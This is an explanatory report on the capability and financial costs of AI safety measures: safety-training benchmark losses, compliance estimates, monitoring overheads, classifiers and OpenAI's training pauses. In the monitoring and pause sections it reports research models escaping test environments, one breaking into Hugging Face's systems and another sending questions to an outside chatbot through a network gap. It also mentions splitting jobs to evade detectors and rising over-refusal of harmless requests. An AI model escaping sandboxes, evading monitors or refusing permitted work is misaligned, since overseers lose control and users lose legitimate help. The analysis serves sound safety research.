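The OECD found that a fifth of firms gained, so one in five is a rough starting estimate of the chance that a rule makes a particular firm more productive. The estimate should be higher for a well-run firm with money to invest, and lower for a small or struggling one. The GDPR studies suggest a lower estimate for software firms. None of these figures comes from AI companies, so good direct evidence should quickly outweigh them.

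Such evidence would have to show a specific saving or improvement relative to what the firm would have done without the rule. It would also need to include the firms that failed and cover enough years for the investment to pay off. A developer that reports higher sales after adopting a safety measure has met none of these conditions, because its sales might have grown anyway.

Even a rule that costs firms money can be worth having for its benefits to everyone else.

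## What safety training has done to measured capability

The most direct evidence of how safety training affects capability comes from testing the same model before and after it. Researchers have published such comparisons since 2021, with results ranging from a loss of two-thirds of the model's score to a small gain. Much of that spread comes from differences in the training examples and in the version of the model used as the baseline.

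### InstructGPT's lost points

InstructGPT is the best-known early case of capability loss. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, instruction-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples and then applied RLHF. The resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. They recovered much of the loss by continuing to train the model to predict pretraining text during RLHF.

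The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter version. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and the translation is from French to English.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining data mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, with worked examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
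| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation, with worked examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The fix was effective when the prompt contained worked examples. Without them, it recovered only two of the 14 points lost on DROP. Some of that loss may come from the format of the answers, since DROP scores a correct answer lower when it is a full sentence than when it is a bare phrase such as "25 to 44". Worked examples show the model which format to use.

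A heavier penalty for straying from the earlier model was much less effective than mixing in pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its normal strength in a 1.3-billion-parameter version, the lost scores didn't fully return, and the model received much less reward. However, mixing in pretraining text doubled the time this stage of training took.

Although the benchmark scores fell, human raters preferred the new model to GPT-3. They chose the full-size version 85% of the time, and they preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters. Both results can be true because the benchmarks covered tasks that few customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests to OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

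InstructGPT is weak evidence about safety training, though, because its losses came from training it to follow instructions. It had no training specifically to make it harmless, and when Ouyang and colleagues told it to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

### Small models lost and large ones gained

A month later, Anthropic trained models to be harmless as well as helpful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), some crowd workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn what to avoid. The researchers then trained models of many sizes on the combined preferences.

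Safety training sharply lowered the small models' scores on seven tests of knowledge and language. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Models already specialised in Python also improved at programming. Bai and colleagues warned that anyone who had studied only small models could have drawn the wrong conclusion, and cited evidence that larger models are much less prone to forgetting.

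The training probably taught the large models to recognise what the tester wanted. If it had added knowledge or reasoning ability, scores should also have risen on prompts with worked examples, which already get a raw model to answer. Recognising what is wanted does help users, but a developer could get that improvement from instruction tuning alone.

Bai and colleagues also compared their trained models with raw models, so their main results can't isolate the effect of harmlessness training. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay, treats the success of RLHF as an early example of alignment making models more capable. A commenter replied that if raters had rewarded only helpfulness, capability would probably have been no worse and might have been better. Those results can't settle the disagreement.

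Helpfulness and harmlessness did conflict directly. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. A single reward model could learn both from a mixture of the data, and larger reward models did so more easily.

### Averaging the old model with the new

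Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used a better baseline by comparing an instruction-tuned model just before and after RLHF. They used a 3-billion-parameter open model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

As the model's reward increased, its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so part of the loss came from training for too long.

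They then tested ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and restricting which changes the training could make. All of these preserved some ability, but also gave up some reward. The best was almost the simplest, which is to average the weights of the two models:

averaged model = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF

Averaging mixes the weights of the old and new models, and α sets the new model's share. An α of 0 gives the old model, 1 gives the new one, and 0.5 puts every weight halfway between the two. For the same loss of ability, averaging kept more of the reward than nearly all the other methods.

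Training on pretraining text again, which had helped InstructGPT, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks in Lin and colleagues' study, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They think this is because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. They also found that averaging only the lowest layers of the network raised both the reward and the test scores, and they suggest that these layers hold basic features, such as word meanings, that both kinds of task use.

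Given Anthropic's warning about small models, a large model would probably lose less capability than the 3-billion-parameter model did. But a developer who does find a loss can try averaging first, since it needs no new data and almost no computing.

### A thousand refusals and a reasoning model

Much larger losses appeared in 2025, when researchers began safety-training reasoning models. *Safety Tax* started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model made by training an ordinary instruction-tuned model to reason. The researchers trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, in two versions. The DirectRefusal version had the same short piece of thinking before every blunt refusal, while the other, taken from the SafeChain dataset, had a long chain of reasoning before each refusal.

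The paper measured reasoning with AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (harder school mathematics). It measured harm by asking 1,000 harmful questions and having another model judge the answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
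| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on blunt refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's reasoning score. It left the model worse at mathematics and science than it had been before it learned to reason. One likely cause is that the refusal examples taught it to think briefly about everything, but that alone wouldn't push it below that earlier level.

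AIME24 has only 30 questions but counts for a third of the average, as much as the 500 questions of MATH500. The model's fall on AIME24 from 40% to 30% after SafeChain is a fall from 12 correct answers to nine, which could easily be luck. If all 728 questions count equally, the reasoning model's score falls from about 80% to 75% after SafeChain and to 44% after DirectRefusal. The SafeChain loss is probably real but modest, while the DirectRefusal loss is far too large to be chance.

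Two more reasoning models of the same size, tested only on GPQA, each lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one of them, made by DeepSeek, lost one point, or two questions. The other, LIMO, lost eight points without becoming safer, as its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The experiment shows that safety training can badly damage a reasoning model, but it's much weaker evidence that safety training normally does. The safety training consisted of five passes through the 1,000 examples and included no mathematics problems or harmless questions with helpful answers. By contrast, DeepSeek's account of its R1 model, which inspired the experiment, describes a stage that trained for helpfulness and harmlessness while continuing to improve reasoning.

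The paper's main experiments also lack a control trained on unrelated material, so they can't show how much of the 31-point loss came from the safety content and how much came from training on any narrow set of short answers.

### The conflicting SafeChain result

*SafeChain* (2025) trained two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the safety dataset it introduced. Both became safer with almost no loss in mathematics and coding scores, and the paper suggests that some scores may even improve. Training the same models on WJ-40K, a safety dataset that didn't match the way reasoning models write, made them safer but worse at mathematics and coding.

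The results in *Safety Tax* conflict with this less than the paper suggests. A large DeepSeek model had produced the SafeChain examples, and the only model in *Safety Tax* from the same family lost a single point. The clear losses were in models from other families. Both papers therefore fit the idea that safety examples do little damage when they resemble what the model already writes, an explanation *Safety Tax* itself suggests. *Safety Tax* also used only 1,000 of SafeChain's harmful questions, so its training may have missed what the rest of the dataset would have taught.

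Another reason SafeChain reduces capability so little is that it doesn't improve safety very much. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested a SafeChain-trained model against attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, and 45% to 48% of them succeeded. The paper's own method trains a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. The resulting model matched the SafeChain model on mathematics and science, scored a point or two lower on coding, and was much safer.

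A loss of capability is hard to judge without knowing how much safety was gained. In *Safety Tax*, the s1.1 model lost about half a point of reasoning for each point of harm that DirectRefusal removed, and about a quarter of a point for each point that SafeChain removed. SafeChain is therefore the better choice for this model, as long as the developer can accept harmful answers to 31% of harmful questions. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both the loss and the gain, with separate numbers for how much general ability the model forgot and how much its alignment improved.

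### Reasoning training makes models less safe

If safety training that reduces reasoning ability counts as a tax on capability, then reasoning training was a heavy tax on safety in the *Safety Tax* results. It raised the average score by 23 points but also raised harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, the largest change in the table apart from the effect of DirectRefusal.

Reasoning training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data contains nothing dangerous. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this effect using 10,000 harmless examples. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because a science problem mentioned the poison ricin.

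Part of the effect appears without any change to the weights. The Qwen3 models let users turn step-by-step thinking on or off. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that turning it on increased unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second increase could be chance. These increases are much smaller than the 44 points in *Safety Tax*, so the training probably caused most of that damage, rather than the thinking itself.

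Latif and colleagues also repaired one model, VibeThinker-3B, which had given unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for the model it was built from. At each step, the repair method made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored their answers for safety and helpfulness, and moved the weights towards those of the better copies, while also pulling them back towards their starting values. After the model was trained on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, its unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, and it solved one fewer problem on a 200-question mathematics test.

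Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, and the model solved two fewer mathematics problems than the repaired one. In this case, limiting how much the model changed made the safety training more effective. Latif and colleagues ran each method only once, on one model, and had looked at results on the same test prompts during development. The result needs repeating, but it shows that a developer can recover the safety lost in reasoning training without losing the improvement in reasoning.

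### Safety examples in the model's own words

If examples in an unfamiliar style cause the damage, a developer could have the model rewrite them. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* did this with a 7-billion-parameter model related to s1.1. The researchers asked the model to restate each safety example's reasoning and answer in its own words. They kept the original wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task instead of doing it. Then they trained the model on the resulting examples, with all other settings unchanged.

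Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time.

| Safety examples | Reasoning after original examples | Reasoning after rewritten examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

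Rewriting the datasets recovered about three-quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of the loss from R1-ACT, whose examples follow a fixed series of safety checks. It recovered little of the loss from STAR-1, a dataset of reasoning based on written safety policies. None of the rewritten datasets brought the model back to 57.8.

Training on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples also made the model slightly less safe, so part of the 30-point improvement reflects a trade-off with safety. Rewriting may also have changed more than style, because a model that rephrases a fixed line of thinking in its own words may well produce something longer and more varied.

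Some of the scores are also odd. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the reasoning model scored 28.7, half as much as the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The test allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, so some low scores may come from responses that hit the limit before they were finished.

In the same paper, ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which makes the 1,000-example approach look excessive. With more of the original examples, the model drifted further from its starting point and reasoned worse.

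The same dataset can also reduce capability by very different amounts in different models. STAR-1 lowered this model's score by 17 points. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lowered the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by four. The two papers used different tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that no single number can describe how much a safety dataset reduces capability.

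### Rewards and updates that protect reasoning

Sun and colleagues replaced fixed examples with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for checking whether a request was malicious, keeping both its reasoning and its answer harmless, making the two agree, and offering something useful when it refused. They call these rewards verifiable, although another language model does the grading. The same training run also included mathematics, coding and general questions with answers that could be checked more strictly.

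They also changed the updates themselves. In each training step, the safety examples pull the weights in one direction, g, and the reasoning problems pull them in another, r. If the two pulls oppose each other, the method removes the opposing part of the safety update:

corrected g = g − (min(0, g · r) ÷ ‖r‖²) × r

Suppose the model had only two weights, with r = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 2). The safety update g would move the first weight in the direction that hurts reasoning. Since g · r = −1, the formula gives (0, 2), which keeps the part of the safety update that doesn't affect reasoning and removes the part that does. When g · r isn't negative, the formula leaves the safety update unchanged.

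Sun and colleagues report results that are among the best so far. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of safe results rose from 44% to 93%, while the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The average test score rose from 73.4 to 73.8 in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 45.9 to 47.4 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU, the one general test reported.

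Some individual scores changed more than these small averages. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one coding test and gained a little on others. It was also given maths and coding practice, which might have raised the scores of a model without safety training, so the loss from safety training may be larger than this comparison shows. These tests also don't measure whether the model refuses more harmless requests. After the full training, it refused 22% of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious, up from 5%.

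The formula's guarantee is also limited to small steps and to abilities that the practice problems represent. If those problems cover mathematics but not French, a model could keep its mathematical ability and still lose its French.

Removing the correction lowered scores by about 2.5 points on MATH500 and one on coding, and made the model slightly less safe. Removing the reasoning practice lowered the MATH500 score by about as much and the coding score by more. Both parts appear to help, though a single comparison of a few points is weak evidence for either.

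*Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) also trained models to keep both their reasoning and their answers safe, and found that adding a penalty for mismatches between the two improved safety and raised scores on all four reasoning tests. It compared these models with models given the same safety training without the penalty, so the result shows that the penalty improves the training method, but not that models score higher with safety training than without it.

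### Changing the pretraining data

Developers can also remove dangerous or offensive text from the pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues describe an early example from 2021, in which Ngo and others removed documents that a language model associated with a list of harmful phrases. Models trained on the remaining text produced less harmful writing but were slightly worse at predicting text in general. Ouyang and colleagues also cite research showing that efforts to reduce toxic language can make models worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because some documents are wrongly labelled as toxic.

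When developers keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, they intend some loss of capability. A model that never read about growing a certain pathogen can't help a terrorist grow it, but it can't help a vaccine researcher either. A fair assessment would therefore need separate scores for the excluded subject, for neighbouring subjects such as general microbiology, and for unrelated ones such as coding. The developer intends the loss in the excluded subject, whereas a loss in coding would be an unintended side effect, which is what "tax" usually means in this context.

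Pretraining data filters are harder to reverse than the external filters on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic can loosen for vetted users. A company that leaves virology out of the pretraining data would have to train a second model to serve virologists, or at least train the first one on the missing material.

*Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic documents to the training data, which made models better aligned with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The method doesn't obviously require developers to filter the rest of the data. The researchers expect minor changes to deal with the remaining capability loss, but they haven't yet demonstrated this.

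### Forgetting, poor data or real conflict

A lower score after safety training has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response. The model may have forgotten things, as it might after any further training. The safety examples may have been bad. Or safety and capability may conflict, so that no method could fully achieve both.

Forgetting is common even in training that has nothing to do with safety. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models forgot after training on either general instructions or legal text. Which of the two did more damage depended on the model and the ability. The collapse of safety after reasoning training looks similar. Training on mathematics problems weakens refusals even though the problems don't encourage harmful answers, presumably because the model no longer practises refusing. A developer can reduce this kind of loss by training for all the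 desired abilities and behaviours together or by averaging weights.

Poor data is the best-supported explanation for the largest losses. The rewriting experiment kept the model, the harmful questions and the training settings the same, and recovered 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal. The rewritten examples taught almost as much refusal, so most of that loss couldn't have come from a conflict between refusing and reasoning.

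The lost reasoning ability may not be entirely gone. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews evidence that later training often changes a model's refusals more easily than its underlying knowledge. According to the survey, this evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that reasoning is always untouched.

Conflict between safety training and capability is easiest to find where the safe answer and the capable answer differ. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to the document a user gives them or quietly substitute something else. The researchers removed only the safety data from post-training, which gave them something close to the helpful-only baseline that most studies lack. On safety-related material, models trained without the safety data were more faithful to the document, by 2.2 points after the first stage of training and 7.5 points after the next. On ordinary material,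 they were slightly less faithful.

Safety training could conflict with capability on some tasks but not others. If a historian asks for an exact summary of a propaganda leaflet, a model that has learned to avoid repeating such claims may soften them without saying so, making the summary wrong. Better wording in the training data can't fully remove this conflict, because the model still has to choose between repeating the leaflet's claims and avoiding them. It faces no similar choice when solving a geometry problem.

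The opposing updates that Sun and colleagues corrected could reflect a wider conflict between safety and capability, but they could equally come from poor data. An example that teaches the model to answer briefly will counteract training on a problem that needs long reasoning, whatever the example is about.

The 30-point losses seem to result from crude training, and careful methods have cut the loss on mathematics, coding and science tests to at most a point or two in the models tested. The remaining conflict between safety and capability is probably concentrated in subjects close to real harm, which those tests barely cover. The evidence comes mostly from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none of these studies compares a released commercial model with its own helpful-only version.

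*Safety Tax* lacks a control that would be easy to run. Training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips. Training the same base model for ten minutes on 1,000 short, repetitive answers about cooking instead would show how much of the 31-point loss was due to safety.

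## Spending, running costs and delay

Benchmark scores don't measure what safety costs a developer. Training a model on a thousand refusals for ten minutes costs very little, but a large developer also pays people to write examples and test models, pays for computing time to monitor models, and loses sales when it holds a model back.

### What developers spend on safety

Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, a figure that is now mostly of historical interest. Aligning a larger model may be no harder, but he points out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

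Leike also argued that research into a permanent solution to alignment shouldn't count as a cost of today's models, which don't need one. A company's safety budget may cover that research as well as work on its current model, so dividing the whole budget by the cost of the current model would overstate the alignment tax.

The stages after pretraining took about 16% of Olmo 3's training time. Safety training can only have been part of those stages, so 16% is a rough upper limit on its share of the computing used to train the model.

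Figures for staff are harder to find. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. The newspaper gives no source for the number. If the number is right, and each engineer costs a generous $1 million a year, the total is $150 million a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year at $16.286 billion, so the engineers would cost about 0.5% of a year's revenue at that rate.

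This move probably costs Anthropic more than the 150 engineers' salaries, since it also loses whatever products they would have built. But some of their new work is on reliability, which customers pay for and Anthropic would have needed anyway.

The revenue figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, Anthropic must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It may therefore spend some money on safety that it never expects to recover, so the spending alone isn't evidence that safety pays for itself.

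The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to make such costs look small, while a company arguing against a new rule has a reason to make them look large. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that tighter security in its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a dollar amount for either.

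### What AI laws add

The cost of legal duties is easier to estimate, because they consist largely of testing and paperwork. In December 2023, shortly before the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, by the policy organisation The Future Society, estimated that the Act would cost developers of general-purpose models 0.07% to 1.34% of their investment in each model. This is far below the disputed 17% for high-risk systems, mainly because general-purpose models cost so much more to build.

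For internal evaluation, one of the estimate's three parts, The Future Society assumed that a developer would hire five extra people for three months. Three are legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year each, and two are researchers on about €425,000 each, the highest salary it could find in an Anthropic job advertisement. Their pay for the three months comes to about €362,500. In the estimate, the work takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model.

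An external evaluation costs about €92,000, which pays for ten days of outside experts, the developer's staff who help them, and a flat fee. The Future Society assumed that the smallest models it considered had a 10% chance of failing and needing a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost to about €101,000. For the largest models, it assumed a 90% chance of failure and a longer evaluation. Technical documentation and a quality management system add a flat €360,000.

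The table adds up these costs for models of different sizes. The size is the number of calculations in training, which developers call FLOP.

| Calculations in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
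| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment rises 33-fold between the top and bottom rows, as larger models need more chips, while the compliance cost less than doubles. No private company had trained a model as large as the one in the bottom row, so the 0.07% was an extrapolation.

The Future Society made some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a team in addition to the testers a company already has. It also counted the full cost of the quality management system for every model, although a company can reuse the system. But it left out the yearly cost of maintaining that system, which CEPS had estimated at up to €71,400.

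A bigger problem is that the investment includes the full purchase price of the chips. The figure for GPT-4 is based on about 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, and a developer can reuse them for the next model. If only a quarter of the hardware cost is assigned to one model, the share rises but stays small, going from 0.07% to 0.26% for the largest model and from 1.34% to about 1.7% for the smallest.

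Staff costs matter more for small developers. The Future Society assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, half of what OpenAI spent in 2022. A start-up that trained the smallest model with a €5 million payroll would spend about 3.3% of its investment on compliance. That might be affordable, but it's well above the range the analysis reports.

The Future Society used the estimate to argue for stricter rules, which it already wanted, so its conclusion that the costs are "negligible" deserves some caution. But the calculations are open, and the main result holds under fairly large changes to the assumptions. The estimate's relevance to current law is more doubtful, because it covers the cost of complying with a draft article from the European Parliament, and the final Act has different duties for general-purpose models.

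The estimate also leaves out safety training, because developers already trained models to avoid harmful speech. That exclusion is right for estimating the cost of a law, but it means the 0.07% figure omits most of the total cost of making a model safe.

Separate laws can require much of the same work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law on frontier models and the EU's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. If each law alone would take 1,000 hours of work, and 700 of those hours are the same for both, the two together would take 1,300 hours. Adding the separate estimates would give 2,000 hours, which overstates the work by more than half. The same applies to New York's frontier law wherever its requirements overlap with the others.

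Some developers also plan to do more than these laws require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be a cost for every run, whereas The Future Society assumed one set of documents for each model.

### The cost of watching a model

Testing and paperwork end when the model is ready, but monitoring continues as long as the model runs. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when one of its research models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's reasoning and actions.

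OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce text, as opposed to the computing used to train it. If monitored inference made up 30% of a company's research computing, monitoring would add about 6% to the company's research computing bill.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* instead described the change as "increasing compute overhead by 20% during development". That would be right only if all development computing were monitored inference. eWeek also reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, customers won't pay for the monitoring directly. OpenAI still has to pay for it, so the money must come from its profits, its investors or other spending.

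The amount of monitored computing has grown since August. At first the rule applied to training and tests in which capable models use tools, and to all tool use by Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on new OpenAI safety rules, states that by November the company monitored all inference by frontier models, both in research and when its own staff used them. This can be a lot of computing, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem.

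Monitoring can also interrupt work. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. A false alarm that takes longer to rule out could therefore stop an expensive training run. Spending on monitoring doesn't guarantee certainty either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning, which the investigators read among other things, doesn't always reflect its real goals.

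Filters on a released model also have running costs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference and caused an additional 0.38% of real traffic to be refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth as much computing as the single large classifier Anthropic used as a baseline.

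### Expensive checks on a few tasks

The newer classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring save money in the same way. A cheap detector looks at everything, and only the suspicious cases get an expensive check. The effect on the average bill is

increase in average bill = s + f × c

where s is the cost of the cheap detector, f is the share of tasks it flags, and c is the cost of the expensive check. Both costs are relative to the cost of doing the task. The table assumes that the detector adds 1% to every task.

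| Share of tasks flagged | Cost of the expensive check | Increase in average bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 times the task | 1,001% |
| 10% | 10 times the task | 101% |
| 1% | 10 times the task | 11% |
| 1% | 2 times the task | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 times the task | 2% |

A developer could probably afford to check the riskiest 1% of tasks at ten times their cost, but never all of them. This weakens the argument that competition will always eliminate expensive safety measures. Leike thought that even a 10% tax on performance might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. A developer that flags 1% of tasks can spend several times the cost of each one on checking it and still keep the overall tax under 10%.

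The calculation assumes that flagged tasks are about as large as the others, but they may well be larger. An agent that works for two days on a company's servers is riskier than a chatbot that answers a question, and it uses far more computing. If the flagged 1% of tasks accounts for 20% of all computing, a check that costs ten times as much as the task itself would triple the total bill.

The detector also has to flag the right tasks. Suppose 1,000 of a million tasks are dangerous, and the detector flags 10,000, including 900 of the dangerous ones. The compute-intensive check then examines 9,100 harmless tasks, and 100 dangerous tasks never reach it. The wasted checks use only computing, which is much better for users than 9,100 refusals. The 100 missed tasks are the more serious problem, particularly if an attacker learns to split a dangerous job into parts that look harmless.

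### OpenAI's two pauses

A developer can also slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

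The next pause began on 20 September. An agent in training, working on a task that involved searching for information, used a gap in the network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job kept running for two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added blocks at two layers.

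Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services, so the company kept earning money from its existing models. But it permanently lost some work. According to 北京商报, OpenAI won't restart the training run in which the incident happened and will begin a new one with more alignment training.

During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. We can't attribute the whole delay to the pause, because the model would have needed more work even if all training had continued.

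### What eleven days are worth

If all of a company's chips sat idle for 11 days, the company would lose 3% of the year's computing. OpenAI lost less than that because it kept serving customers and could use some of the other chips for permitted research.

The value of the progress it gave up is harder to estimate, but we can put a rough ceiling on it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a pause of d days stopped all of this progress, then afterwards

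extra cost of the same score = 13^(d ÷ 365) − 1

The 11-day pause would leave costs about 8% higher, so a task that would have cost $1.00 by the end of the pause would cost $1.08 instead. The increase would be 10% for the two-week pause and 19% for both pauses together. The effect compounds, so holding back all progress for three months would leave costs about 90% higher than without the delay.

The 8% figure is almost certainly too high for OpenAI's pause. Costs also fall because of better chips, more efficient software and smaller models, and a pause in training the largest models doesn't stop work on any of these. Researchers can use the time to analyse old results and prepare the next run, then partly catch up once training resumes. The 8% figure would be an upper limit only if 13-fold a year were the fastest pace OpenAI could have kept up. At 100-fold a year, the figure for 11 days would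 be about 15%.

By the same formula, about 26 days of falling costs would offset the 20% monitoring cost. A customer comparing this year's monitored model with last year's unmonitored one would hardly notice the extra cost. But a rival's costs fall too, so a company that pays 20% more than its rival for the same computing is still at a disadvantage a year later.

When a release is late, the company loses only the extra profit that the new model would have earned over the old one, so an 8% higher cost doesn't mean an 8% loss of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day. If a company of that size expected a new model to raise sales by 10%, an 11-day delay would cost it about $99 million in sales, and less in profit because serving customers costs money. Multiplying 11 days by its entire daily revenue gives $990 million, which is ten times the lost sales.

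The total loss also depends on whether later models are delayed. The company loses those sales once if the next model arrives on schedule, but it has a similar loss with each new release if every later model arrives 11 days late.

The Future Society's estimate prices three months of internal evaluation at the evaluators' salaries, €362,500, and leaves out the cost of delay. That's about right if the developer tests the model while finishing other work. But if a finished model has to wait three months for approval, the delay could easily cost more than the salaries.

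### Losing a lead and losing time

A pause can lose a company its lead over rivals, and it can delay the benefits of AI for everyone. These losses often differ greatly in size. If OpenAI alone pauses for 11 days, its rivals gain 11 days on it, but customers can still buy a better model from somebody else. Much of OpenAI's loss is then its rivals' gain and adds little to society's loss. If all developers pause together, none of them falls behind, but the public waits 11 days longer for better medicines, software and whatever else AI might provide.

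The harm from losing lead time also depends on how close the race is. An 11-day pause would put a company behind if it had been five days ahead, but not if it had been 60 days ahead. Falling behind matters most if the winner gains the kind of decisive lead that Kokotajlo described.

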